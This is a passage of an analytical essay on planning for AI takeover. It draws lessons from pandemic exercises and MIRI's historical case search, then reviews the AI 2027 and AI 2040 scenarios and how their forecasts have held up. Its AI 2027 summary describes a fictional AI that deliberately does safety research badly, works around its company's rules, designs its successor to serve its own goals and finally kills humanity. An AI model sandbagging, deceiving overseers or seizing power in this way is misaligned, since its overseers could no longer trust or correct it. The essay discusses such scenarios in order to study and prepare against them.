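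*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to plans that did not anticipate transmission by people without symptoms. This explanation is only partly convincing. Hallett's table lists symptomless infection as widespread in every influenza pandemic since 1918, but not in SARS. Symptomless spread was therefore a bigger problem for the small SARS scenario, in which officials relied on basic contact tracing.

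The influenza planners' more serious mistake was to treat the spread of any new virus as unstoppable. Influenza typically passes from one person to the next in two or three days, which leaves little time to trace contacts. Covid-19 at first took about five days. Tracing was still hard, but with preparation it would have had a better chance of working than against influenza. The planners had also relied on stockpiled influenza antivirals, which were no use against a coronavirus.

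Hancock told the inquiry that the failure to plan for stopping a pandemic was a much bigger error than preparing for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for leaving it unexamined. But his claim is supported by the fact that the planners had the scale of the disaster roughly right. The players in Cygnus faced 200,000 to 400,000 deaths, and the real total fell within that range, though over a longer period and with lockdowns and vaccines to hold it down. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed with Hancock's criticism, but defended having a practical plan for when everything else fails.

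The practical result was a shortage of tests. Public Health England considered a few hundred cases of a dangerous emerging disease "large scale". Its officials acknowledged in January 2017 that laboratories might run short of capacity, but the agency took no steps to expand it. In spring 2020 the government abandoned community testing just as infections were rising rapidly, and then had to build mass testing and tracing from scratch. The BBC reports that Jeremy Hunt, Hancock's predecessor, told the inquiry Britain might have avoided the first lockdown if it had learned from other countries. Nobody can verify that claim, but earlier investment in testing would have given ministers another option.

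### What did transfer

Some of the preparation for influenza was useful against Covid-19. After Cygnus, ministers had officials draft emergency legislation, which reportedly became the basis of the Coronavirus Bill that Parliament rushed through in March 2020, according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*. The government's influenza modelling group switched to modelling Covid-19. Clinical researchers had already written a study protocol for any severe new infection, and they activated it in January 2020. Hallett recommends funding more of these "hibernated" studies, which researchers can quickly adapt to a new outbreak.

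Even preparations for a different emergency helped. Hancock told the inquiry that work on medicine supplies for a no-deal exit from the European Union had kept intensive care units from running out of drugs. As with War Plan Orange, the preparations that remained useful tended to be those that depended least on the details of the threat.

The warning about social care also proved relevant. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without a test. The participants in Cygnus had worried mainly about whether social care had enough capacity and had not considered that discharged patients might bring the infection with them. Heeding their warning would therefore have dealt with only part of the danger.

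### Crimson Contagion

The United States ran a comparable set of exercises, Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists brought a new strain of bird flu home from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths. Officials from 12 states and 19 federal departments and agencies took part. They disagreed over which agency was in charge, states did not know how to request supplies, and American manufacturers could not produce enough protective equipment.

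The *New York Times* published these findings from a draft report in March 2020. The White House told the newspaper that it had responded by issuing an executive order to improve influenza vaccines and moving to increase funding for pandemic threats. The vaccine order addressed influenza and did little to prepare the country for a coronavirus.

The American government had about five months between the main exercise and the country's first Covid-19 case, too little time to build factories. Britain had more than three years after Cygnus, so its unfinished work is stronger evidence of neglect. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international comparison of preparedness, ranked the United States first and Britain second.

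### What Britain has changed

In July 2021 the government replaced its influenza board with one responsible for a broad range of pandemics. The new board soon found that the risk assessments still contained no full analysis of measures such as lockdown, which had contributed to a 25 percent fall in economic output between February and April 2020. In 2022 officials added more general pandemic scenarios to the national assessment. Hallett welcomed this as work in progress, but she criticised the government's wider Resilience Framework of December 2022 for vague actions with timescales extending to 2030. The director of the government's crisis unit admitted there was no new money for the framework.

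Hallett recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios, considering how to prevent each emergency, and reviewing the strategy at least every three years. The inquiry's second report, on decisions during the pandemic, repeated the call for multiple scenarios, according to *Covid Inquiry* (2025) on the local blog East Devon Watch.

The government later ran a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Mengesha and colleagues report that in 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a red team challenge the assessment. They add that the government's risk assessment still leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or below a set likelihood. Hallett had wanted officials to give less weight to likelihood, because unlikely events also need plans.

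### Two failures with different remedies

Britain's influenza plan did not fit the Covid-19 pandemic, and the country had also failed to act on lessons it had already written down. If officials had acted on all 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus by January 2020, hospitals, mortuaries and care services would have been better prepared, and ministers would have had clearer messages for the public. The country would still have had no mass testing and no plan for a lockdown, because the exercise began too late in its simulated outbreak to teach much about either.

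Better planning could have prevented much of the first failure. Without predicting Covid-19 itself, officials could have considered a virus that combined features of diseases they already knew, and asked how they would stop it. Planning across a range of scenarios, for which capability-based planning is one proposed method, would have made them more likely to do so. Building enough testing capacity would have cost far more than this planning, and ministers might have refused to fund it.

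A better plan would not by itself have prevented the second failure. The lessons from Cygnus were clear enough, but the people responsible for acting on them lacked staff, and ministers had moved on to other problems. Hallett recommends that governments publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six. This would make neglect easier to see, but someone with authority and a budget would still have to decide to do the work.

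People planning for an AI takeover could repeat Britain's first mistake by preparing only for small incidents that a company can contain and catastrophes that nobody can stop, with no plan for a system that has spread widely but that people could still slow down. Containment may be impossible beyond some level of AI capability. But British planners believed something similar about viruses, so they never built or rehearsed the measures that might have proved them wrong.

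## The 2013 search for cases of successful planning decades ahead

People who wanted to prepare for advanced AI in 2013 lacked the experience that American naval officers had of war and British officials had of epidemics, and they thought it might be decades away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI, therefore looked for earlier cases in which people had prepared well for something new and distant. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to develop an objection to MIRI's mission: even if AI was somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of the century, "how on earth can we know what to do about it now"?

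The question came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, as Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) explain in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, their published email exchange. Aaronson thought AI was probably several centuries away, and told them that his view of the most pressing tasks would almost certainly change if he gave real weight to AI arriving within a few decades. So MIRI set out to test a stronger objection than Aaronson's, one that a person could hold while expecting AI this century.

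Muehlhauser suspected history might show that it is hard to improve a particular distant event by targeting it, because the attempt might have no lasting effect, fail to affect the event or backfire. If so, MIRI's mathematical research on safe AI was unlikely to help, and people would do better to prepare broadly, for example by improving the institutions that make decisions in any crisis. For an AI takeover, targeted preparation could mean writing a procedure for shutting down one kind of system, while broad preparation could mean training officials to handle emergencies they do not understand.

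### What Sinick found

Sinick introduced the project on the forum LessWrong in a 2013 post, also called *Can we know what to do about AI?* The post lists 11 candidates, mostly people who had predicted something at least ten years ahead and acted on the prediction. Sinick worked through them between June and August.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resources, had a reputation as a failed prophecy of doom, and Sinick at first agreed. The oldest author was 31, two had not finished their doctorates, and the book seemed to overlook that people can substitute one resource for another. On 22 June he declared the investigation complete without having read the book. Muehlhauser asked whether it had really missed the point about substitution. By 7 July Sinick had read most of the book and reversed his verdict. It discussed substitution at length, and argued that even with unlimited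 resources, exponential growth could produce enough pollution to bring a society down. Its main claim was that if resource use kept growing exponentially, society would probably collapse by 2100.

MIRI concluded that the book made no significant prediction that had turned out wrong. This is weak evidence of the book's accuracy, because nobody could have refuted a conditional claim about 2100 by 2013. The book also recommended no specific policies, so the case shows little about whether early action works. It does show that a quick look at a historical case can be misleading, and Sinick gave most of the other cases only a quick look.

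Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish scientist, calculated in 1896 how much the Earth would warm as carbon dioxide built up in the air. According to MIRI, scientists still use his equation. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to benefit humanity. Hardly anyone acted on his work, which was fortunate because believing all of it would have given people a reason to burn coal faster. Even the correct part was disputable at the time, because Knut Ångström had a rival model in which extra carbon dioxide caused no warming.

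This is the most instructive of Sinick's cases. Someone could correctly understand how an AI system might escape control and still choose a measure that makes matters worse, because the right measure also depends on when the escape happens and what would help people.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener believed that automation would leave low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression, and he tried to change the outcome himself. Union leaders paid him little attention in the mid-1940s, but in 1949 Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, was more receptive. Sinick, who relied largely on a later summary of Wiener's views, thought them naive because Wiener ignored how markets adjust and seemed to revise his opinion very little as evidence came in. MIRI allowed that the mass unemployment might still come.

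In 1960 Wiener also warned that machines could do unintended damage faster than people could understand and stop it, which is close to what people now call loss of control. Sinick fairly judged the warning too vague to check, but it could still describe a real danger.

### Szilard's patent and the cases set aside

Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, looked like a better example. He secretly patented the idea in 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon, and Muehlhauser had once cited this as a successful effort to keep the idea from the Nazis. Sinick set the case aside because he thought the danger was obvious, since anything that releases so much energy can destroy things, and Szilard, who was Jewish, had fled the Nazis.

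MIRI later returned to the case in a 72-page study by Katja Grace. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (April 2014), Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how a patent was supposed to help, given that patents usually make things more public. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which nobody had independently checked. She concluded that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention, and that it is unclear which of the two Szilard wanted.

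Szilard had more success persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France declined to suppress a paper. Its publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. Szilard probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of nuclear weapons. Their warning prompted the government to form a committee on uranium, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Szilard may have changed little, even though he correctly foresaw nuclear weapons and spent years acting on that prediction.

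One case cannot show that such efforts usually fail. Ord (2022), an Oxford philosopher who has also studied the atomic bomb for lessons, recommends reading its history as an account of a similar situation and warns against using it as an exact guide.

Sinick set other cases aside because he could not connect the preparation to the outcome. Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of reactor safety estimated that core damage would occur once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500 years of operation, though in a type of reactor the study had not covered. The study also mentioned tidal waves as a possible cause of disaster, decades before one struck a Japanese nuclear plant. But the study has 21 volumes, and Sinick suspected that people had picked out the successful prediction afterwards. The several hundred war games at Newport have the same problem.

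China's one-child policy was a targeted measure on an enormous scale. Fertility fell from 5.9 children per woman in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, around the time the policy began, and then more slowly to 1.63. Sinick could not tell how much of the later fall the policy caused, and he guessed that the policy did more harm than good.

The Ford Foundation's work in India comes closest to the broad preparation Muehlhauser had in mind. The economist Lant Pritchett credited India's quick recovery from its 1991 financial crisis to a think tank the foundation had set up about ten years earlier. In his account, the think tank seemed to achieve nothing for a decade, but it had influenced most of the people who steered the recovery, which brought gains in the trillions of dollars. Sinick could not find a source to confirm the story. The evidence for broad preparation was therefore no better than the evidence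 for targeted preparation, and it may always be harder to get, because a general improvement in people's judgement is hard to detect in any single decision.

MIRI published the results as a first instalment and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about its main questions. Sinick had never looked into asteroid defence or computer security, and had read little more than an encyclopedia article on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set safety guidelines for research on recombinant DNA.

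### Remembered because they came true

A LessWrong reader pointed out that people know about many of these cases because the prediction came true or had an effect, so the proportion of successes on the list is almost meaningless.

The distortion can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people issue 1,000 warnings about the distant future and 50 (5%) prove correct. Later generations remember half of the correct warnings (25) and 2% of the other 950 (19). A researcher who collects famous warnings finds that 25 of 44 were correct, a success rate of 57%, more than eleven times the true rate.

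People can also underrate successful preparation in hindsight, because it prevents the disaster that would have shown its worth. Another reader suggested the Y2K repairs, which programmers made before 2000 to software that could not handle the new year's date. When Sinick asked how serious the threat had been, the reader could offer only competing estimates, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs.

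Sinick replied that he was not simply counting successes and failures. This defence is reasonable, since the first reader had already granted that systematic differences between the two could be interesting. The cases of Arrhenius and Szilard illustrate how preparation can go wrong, although the list cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Twenty more leads and no clear case

Seven years later, another research group, AI Impacts, searched again with explicit criteria. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) scored each case from 0 to 10 on seven features that make preparing for AI difficult. A case scored highly if people acted many years ahead, against a severe and novel threat, based on a complex prediction, and without the support of most scientists. It also scored highly if their solution had few other uses and they got little feedback while developing it.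 The number of years and the lack of feedback counted most toward the total.

Rick Korzekwa found no clear example of a prescient action among 20 leads. He spent about 30 minutes on each, and the whole project took 10 to 20 hours. The average score was 5.6, and no lead scored higher than Szilard, whom he included for comparison and who scored 7.24. Korzekwa judged six cases worth more research, although he describes only five. The highest-scoring was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin could make microbes resistant, but Korzekwa did not know what effect the warning had.

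This is weak evidence that no such cases exist. Sinick needed two weeks and a whole book to discover that he was wrong about *The Limits to Growth*. Korzekwa's margins of error were so wide that more than half of his cases might have outscored Szilard after a few more hours of research. AI Impacts was also looking specifically for people who prepared with almost no feedback. War Plan Orange would have scored badly on that criterion because officers tested it in games every year. The search therefore suggests that successful preparation without feedback is rare or hard to find, but it does not show how well people do when they can test their plans.

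More usefully, Korzekwa found feedback where he had not expected it. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss, who planned to defend their country from fortresses in the Alps, could watch other countries' wars. People preparing for advanced AI might likewise find more feedback than they expect. AI Impacts also considered the opposite possibility, that AI is unusual because people must control it correctly on the first try. Both may be true at different stages, because people can learn from small failures of control, but anything they learned from an irreversible takeover would come too late to use.

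### What to do early and what to leave

A plan that would work can still be made at the wrong time. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asks when an hour of work does the most to prevent human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. His main reason to wait is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best way to deal with it. He calls this nearsightedness.

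Suppose a team in 2014 has 1,000 hours to write a shutdown procedure for dangerous AI. Five designs seem equally likely to become the dangerous one, and a procedure for one is useless against the rest. On average, only 200 of the hours will be useful. If the team waits until it is 90% sure of the design, the average rises to 900. Ord thinks it quite plausible that early research on a specific problem has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. While the team waits, somebody else might also solve the problem or invent tools that make it easier.

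Other kinds of work are more useful when done early. One is what Ord calls course setting, or checking whether an effort is heading the right way and changing direction if it is not. If a group would otherwise spend 20 years preparing for the wrong kind of system, a review that corrects the mistake after two years saves 18 years of work, while one after 15 years saves only five.

Self-improvement is also more useful the earlier it happens. An official who learns at 30 how data centres work can use that knowledge for more than three decades, but one who learns it at 60 will retire soon afterwards. Growth means using resources now to have more of them later. At a real return of 3% a year, invested money doubles in about 23 years. Ord suggests that an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or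 collapse. The hundredfold figure is a guess, and it doesn't exclude recruits who would have joined anyway.

Ord is least sure about serial depth, the need to finish one stage before starting the next, as with the floors of a skyscraper. The business examples he knows of involve delays of only a couple of years. Delays may be longer in government, since installing a shutdown switch for a data centre may first require a new law.

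Overall, Ord advised starting with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most direct work on particular risks for later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or attracts other researchers to it. Flexible resources such as money, skills and political influence keep their value if the threat turns out to be different from what was expected, which is also the best argument for broad preparation. But Ord assumed there was plenty of time, relying on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050.

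### The objection once the systems existed

By 2022 Aaronson had changed his mind. He announced in *OpenAI!* (2022) that he would spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. He recalled his old objection that people knew too little about a future superintelligent AI for anything they did "today" to be useful. He now saw things differently partly because other researchers had begun a mathematical theory he could build on, and partly because language models such as GPT-3 were available for testing ideas. He still defended having waited, because he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream scientists, but he admitted that this defence might be self-serving.

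Expectations about when advanced AI would arrive had also changed. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, argues that it was reasonable to debate whether preparing early was a waste of time when advanced AI seemed decades away. Toner cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend the claim that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. In 2013, Sinick told a sceptical reader that he largely shared the reader's doubts, but would reconsider if he learned of a non-negligible chance of advanced AI within 20 years. Many forecasts now give such a chance within a few years.

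The objection is therefore much weaker as an argument against preparing at all, but it still applies to particular measures. Suppose a targeted plan and a broad one cost the same, and the targeted plan averts ten times as much damage if it fits the event and none if it does not. The targeted plan is the better choice if its chance of fitting exceeds 10%. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because broad training also helps with floods and cyberattacks. In 2013 nobody could have justified an estimate of 10% for a plan against a system that did not exist. Planners can now examine real AI agents and the servers they run on, so a plan for an agent that escapes from one company might well exceed the threshold. They can still only guess the chance that a plan would fit a takeover by a far more capable system.

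Ord's reasoning also implies that more of the effort should go into direct work as the event gets closer, because nearsightedness matters less and recruitment and education have fewer years to produce results. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview about artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, he argues for preparing now in ways that would make sense whether it arrives next year or after 2040. He agrees with his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that work aimed at an early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wants to balance it with work aimed at a later one.

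## AI 2027: one detailed story of a takeover

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known work on an early arrival of advanced AI. It is a story about how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards, with two endings. In one, AI systems kill everyone, and in the other, a small committee ends up with power over humanity's future. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small research group, to write the story. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a champion forecaster, and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the team's material in a livelier style.

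AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario rather than a contingency plan because it assigns no tasks to anyone. Any value it has must come from what its readers and writers do differently before a takeover begins.

### From coding assistant to takeover

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one, DeepCent, and focuses on AI systems that can do AI research. AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier to measure how much these systems speed up that research. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches that figure in early 2026, and the multiplier climbs steeply in 2027.

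| Milestone in the story | Date | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coders, but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 4 |
| AI does the same for all AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| AI is much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

In AI 2027, China steals a copy of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. Later that year OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which its staff can barely understand. Training mostly rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks. It could not distinguish honest statements from ones that merely looked honest, except within a narrow range of checkable claims. Agent-4 therefore treats the company's rules as an annoying constraint and begins to design its successor to serve Agent-4's goals.

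An older model, Agent-3, finds some of the evidence. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that work badly. In October a memo about this leaks to the *New York Times*. A joint committee of company leaders and officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

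*AI 2027* splits into two endings here. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AI spreads through the government and the military, mostly because people want it there, and the United States builds large numbers of robots for it. Once it has enough robots, the AI releases a bioweapon that kills all humans. In the slowdown ending, the Americans bring in outside researchers and switch to systems whose written reasoning people can read. They eventually build a superintelligence that serves the committee, which happens to use its power fairly well. The authors recommend neither course. They admit in a note that the hopeful ending was harder to write, because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

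### Writing forwards

*AI 2027* was written in chronological order. The first period ran up to mid-2025, and the rest was written by asking "what would happen next" until the story reached an ending. That draft was then discarded and the process repeated. *AI 2027* also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Kokotajlo had tried the method four years earlier in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), written for a workshop on short fictional accounts of AI's future. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He argued that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run forwards and don't happen in order to prove a point. Writing forwards is a sensible but partial precaution, because an author who already fears extinction can still pick, at every step,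 the event that leads towards it.

The essay came out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The *AI 2027* team credits it with predicting four developments:

- chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers
- inference scaling, in which developers let a model use more computing power on each question
- sweeping controls on exports of AI chips
- training runs that cost $100 million

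Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the date could mistake the essay for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years.

The team also concedes that the essay got many things wrong. Kokotajlo expected AI systems to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022, about three years earlier than he predicted. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into a few ideological territories by 2026, which overstates what has happened.

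The essay is better evidence of forecasting skill than most of the cases Sinick collected for MIRI, because it is dated and makes claims that anyone can check. It still shares their selection bias to some degree, since many people wrote about AI's future in 2021 and this essay became famous partly because it turned out to be accurate. The four hits also concern technology, money and trade policy, and none is about an AI system turning against the people who built it.

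### Putting a liability law through the story

The authors think claims about the future are usually too vague to be useful. They argue that describing the whole course of events makes them notice questions they had missed, and that firm predictions let people check years later who was right. They also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios, so that critics would have to say exactly where they disagreed.

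The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends also using scenarios to test policies. Anyone who proposes a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a weakness.

One of the group's examples is liability law. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes AI developers strictly liable, so that they must pay for harm their systems cause even if they were careful. In the story's 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-4 inside the company, where it speeds up research 50-fold, but is unsure whether Agent-4 has the goals it was meant to have. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of the system, but if it stops, DeepCent takes the lead. The law may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it hardly affects this decision, which matters most. Agent-4 has not yet injured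 a customer who could sue, and if it takes over, no court will be left to hear the case.

The exercise shows a real limit of liability. Liability deters people by making them pay after they cause harm, so it works poorly against a harm that leaves nobody to collect. But this conclusion depends on the scenario. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability might help more if the main danger were people misusing AI, or if it were one part of a larger package. A supporter of the law could also write a version in which OpenBrain's insurers insist on stricter tests in 2026 and catch the problem a year earlier. The two sides would then be arguing about how insurers behave, which is better than arguing about whether liability is good in general.

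The group asks writers to check that everyone in the story is following their own incentives. A reader objected that heads of government often act on ego or whim. If so, a story in which everyone acts sensibly may be less realistic than one in which somebody does something foolish.

### Plan A

In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to their own plan, Plan A. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. They assume that American leaders make only good decisions and that everyone else behaves as they normally would, which includes trying to cheat. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

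While drafting the scenario, the authors wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best human coders. But a robust agreement would need ways for each side to check on the other, and much of the necessary technology did not exist. They therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story so that it would be ready in time. The AI Futures Project reports that finding this problem changed the group's current priorities. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander estimates that the technology would take one to two years to get ready, and says he recently recommended grants to organisations working on it.

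This is the best available evidence that writing a takeover scenario can lead to useful work now. The evidence is modest, because the people who changed their minds were the authors, and Alexander does not claim that the drafting led to the grants. Anyone who has studied arms control would also have asked about verification without a story. But the authors had been thinking about AI policy for years, and by their own account they saw the problem only when they had to put events in order.

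Hidden chips are another example. The authors estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and calculate that a government using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade of secret work to gain a decisive advantage. This result helps set the plan's timetable, in which developers pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on alignment before the secret project can catch up. A critic who thinks that 5% of the chips would stay hidden can work out how the plan would have to change.

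In his newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He cites *AI 2040*'s own estimates, which put the chance of Plan A happening at 3–15%, depending on the author, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. His objection succeeds against the American half of the story, because a plan that assumes a wise president cannot show that a real one would sign. The plan can still show whether the agreement would hold if one did, and the 48% estimate is a useful warning that it might not.

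According to Alexander, Kokotajlo defends Plan A as a floor. Someone who wants to ban data centres or weaken safety rules should be able to explain where their proposal leads and whether the result is better than Plan A.

The plan has drawn the specific disagreement its authors wanted. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the plan leaves researchers too free to publish efficient new methods that would let somebody build a superintelligence on modest hardware. Another asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew such a method, since either could then run it in secret and the agreement would be no safer. Neither persuaded the other, but they identified a concrete way the plan might fail.

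### Ten steps at 80%

The more detail a story contains, the less likely it is to come true as written. Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If each step has a 70% chance, the chance of the whole story is under 3%.

Readers tend to find a more detailed story more probable, because detail makes it easier to imagine. This is the conjunction fallacy, and professional forecasters commit it too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second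 event cannot be more probable than the first, because whenever it happens, the first happens too. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting political forecasts, found that scenario exercises can have a similar effect on experts. In experiments he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists on Canada and Japan worked through stories about how various futures might come about. They then raised their estimates for so many of these futures that the probabilities added up to more than 100%, which is impossible. The experts who were most open to different points of view, and who usually forecast best, were the most affected.

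The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger in *Scenario Scrutiny*, which warns that writers may overrate a scenario because they have imagined it in such detail, and feel more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped. The group says that *AI 2027* depicts one of many possible futures, and that people should write many scenarios and prefer policies that would work in most of them.

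A better reply is that most of the details don't matter to the outcome. The takeover in *AI 2027* does not depend on China stealing Agent-2 in February, or on a leak to a newspaper. If only four of the ten steps are essential, the chance that all four happen is about 41%, not 11%. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of every detail gets the probability of this exact story, which isn't useful. Readers who find the story convincing because it is detailed make the opposite mistake and overestimate its probability. As the group admits, a scenario doesn't show which of its details are essential.

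A takeover could also happen in other ways. If five different stories each have an 11% chance and no two can both happen, the chance that one of them happens is 55%. But the stories usually share a requirement. If they all require AI systems to develop goals that people did not intend, and the chance of that is 20%, the total cannot exceed 20%, however many stories there are.

Tetlock's results also raise a problem for the advice to write many scenarios, because the experts in his experiments made their errors after considering several. Writers can reduce the effect by giving the scenarios probabilities that add up to 100%, including one for everything they have not thought of. Planners can also use a scenario without estimating its probability. For example, the gap in verification technology would be worth knowing about even if nothing else in Plan A happened.

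### How the forecast has held up

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what happened. They concluded that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
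| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best score on the software test was 72% when AI 2027 made its prediction, and it then rose by less than a fifth of the expected amount. AI 2027 also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, later found that programmers working on open-source software took longer when they could use AI tools. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not known of this trial and had set its estimate too high.

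The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. With every prediction counted equally, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. The authors instead averaged within each category first, which gave 58–66%, because they were less sure what a given amount of computing power would achieve than how much there would be. That is a good reason, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method. They also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, but grading those takes more discretion, and they were grading their own predictions.

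Other forecasters made similar errors. Respondents to a survey that year expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses that survey, but it is not an independent check because Epoch wrote it with the AI Futures Project.

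The AI 2027 forecasts have moved in both directions. At publication, 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing the *Guardian*, reports that by January 2026 they had moved superintelligence to 2034. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again. It is therefore unwise to make preparations that are only worthwhile if a particular date is right.

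### The curve behind the date

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal found a more basic problem. AI 2027 had based part of its forecast on time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can usually complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version of the forecast model, the time horizon keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

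If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together take a limited time, however many there are:

*5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 50 months*

The model therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in just over four years, and the starting point makes little difference. Ten doublings take about 33 months, but 20 take only 44. A system that starts with a time horizon a thousand times shorter, which is about ten doublings, would therefore reach the same level 11 months later. If doubling times were constant, the delay would be 50 months. As titotal pointed out, a forecast should depend more than this on how capable present systems are.

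The authors had also published a graph with an error in it. In 2025, time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model itself. The same data can count as a clear miss or an almost perfect match, so the closeness of the fit is weak evidence of whether the model was sound. The authors have since built a new model.

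Other critics reject the whole approach. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, argued that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. His argument is strongest against the last part of the race ending, in which factories, armies and governments all reorganise around AI within a few years.

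### A fast forecast and a safe ending

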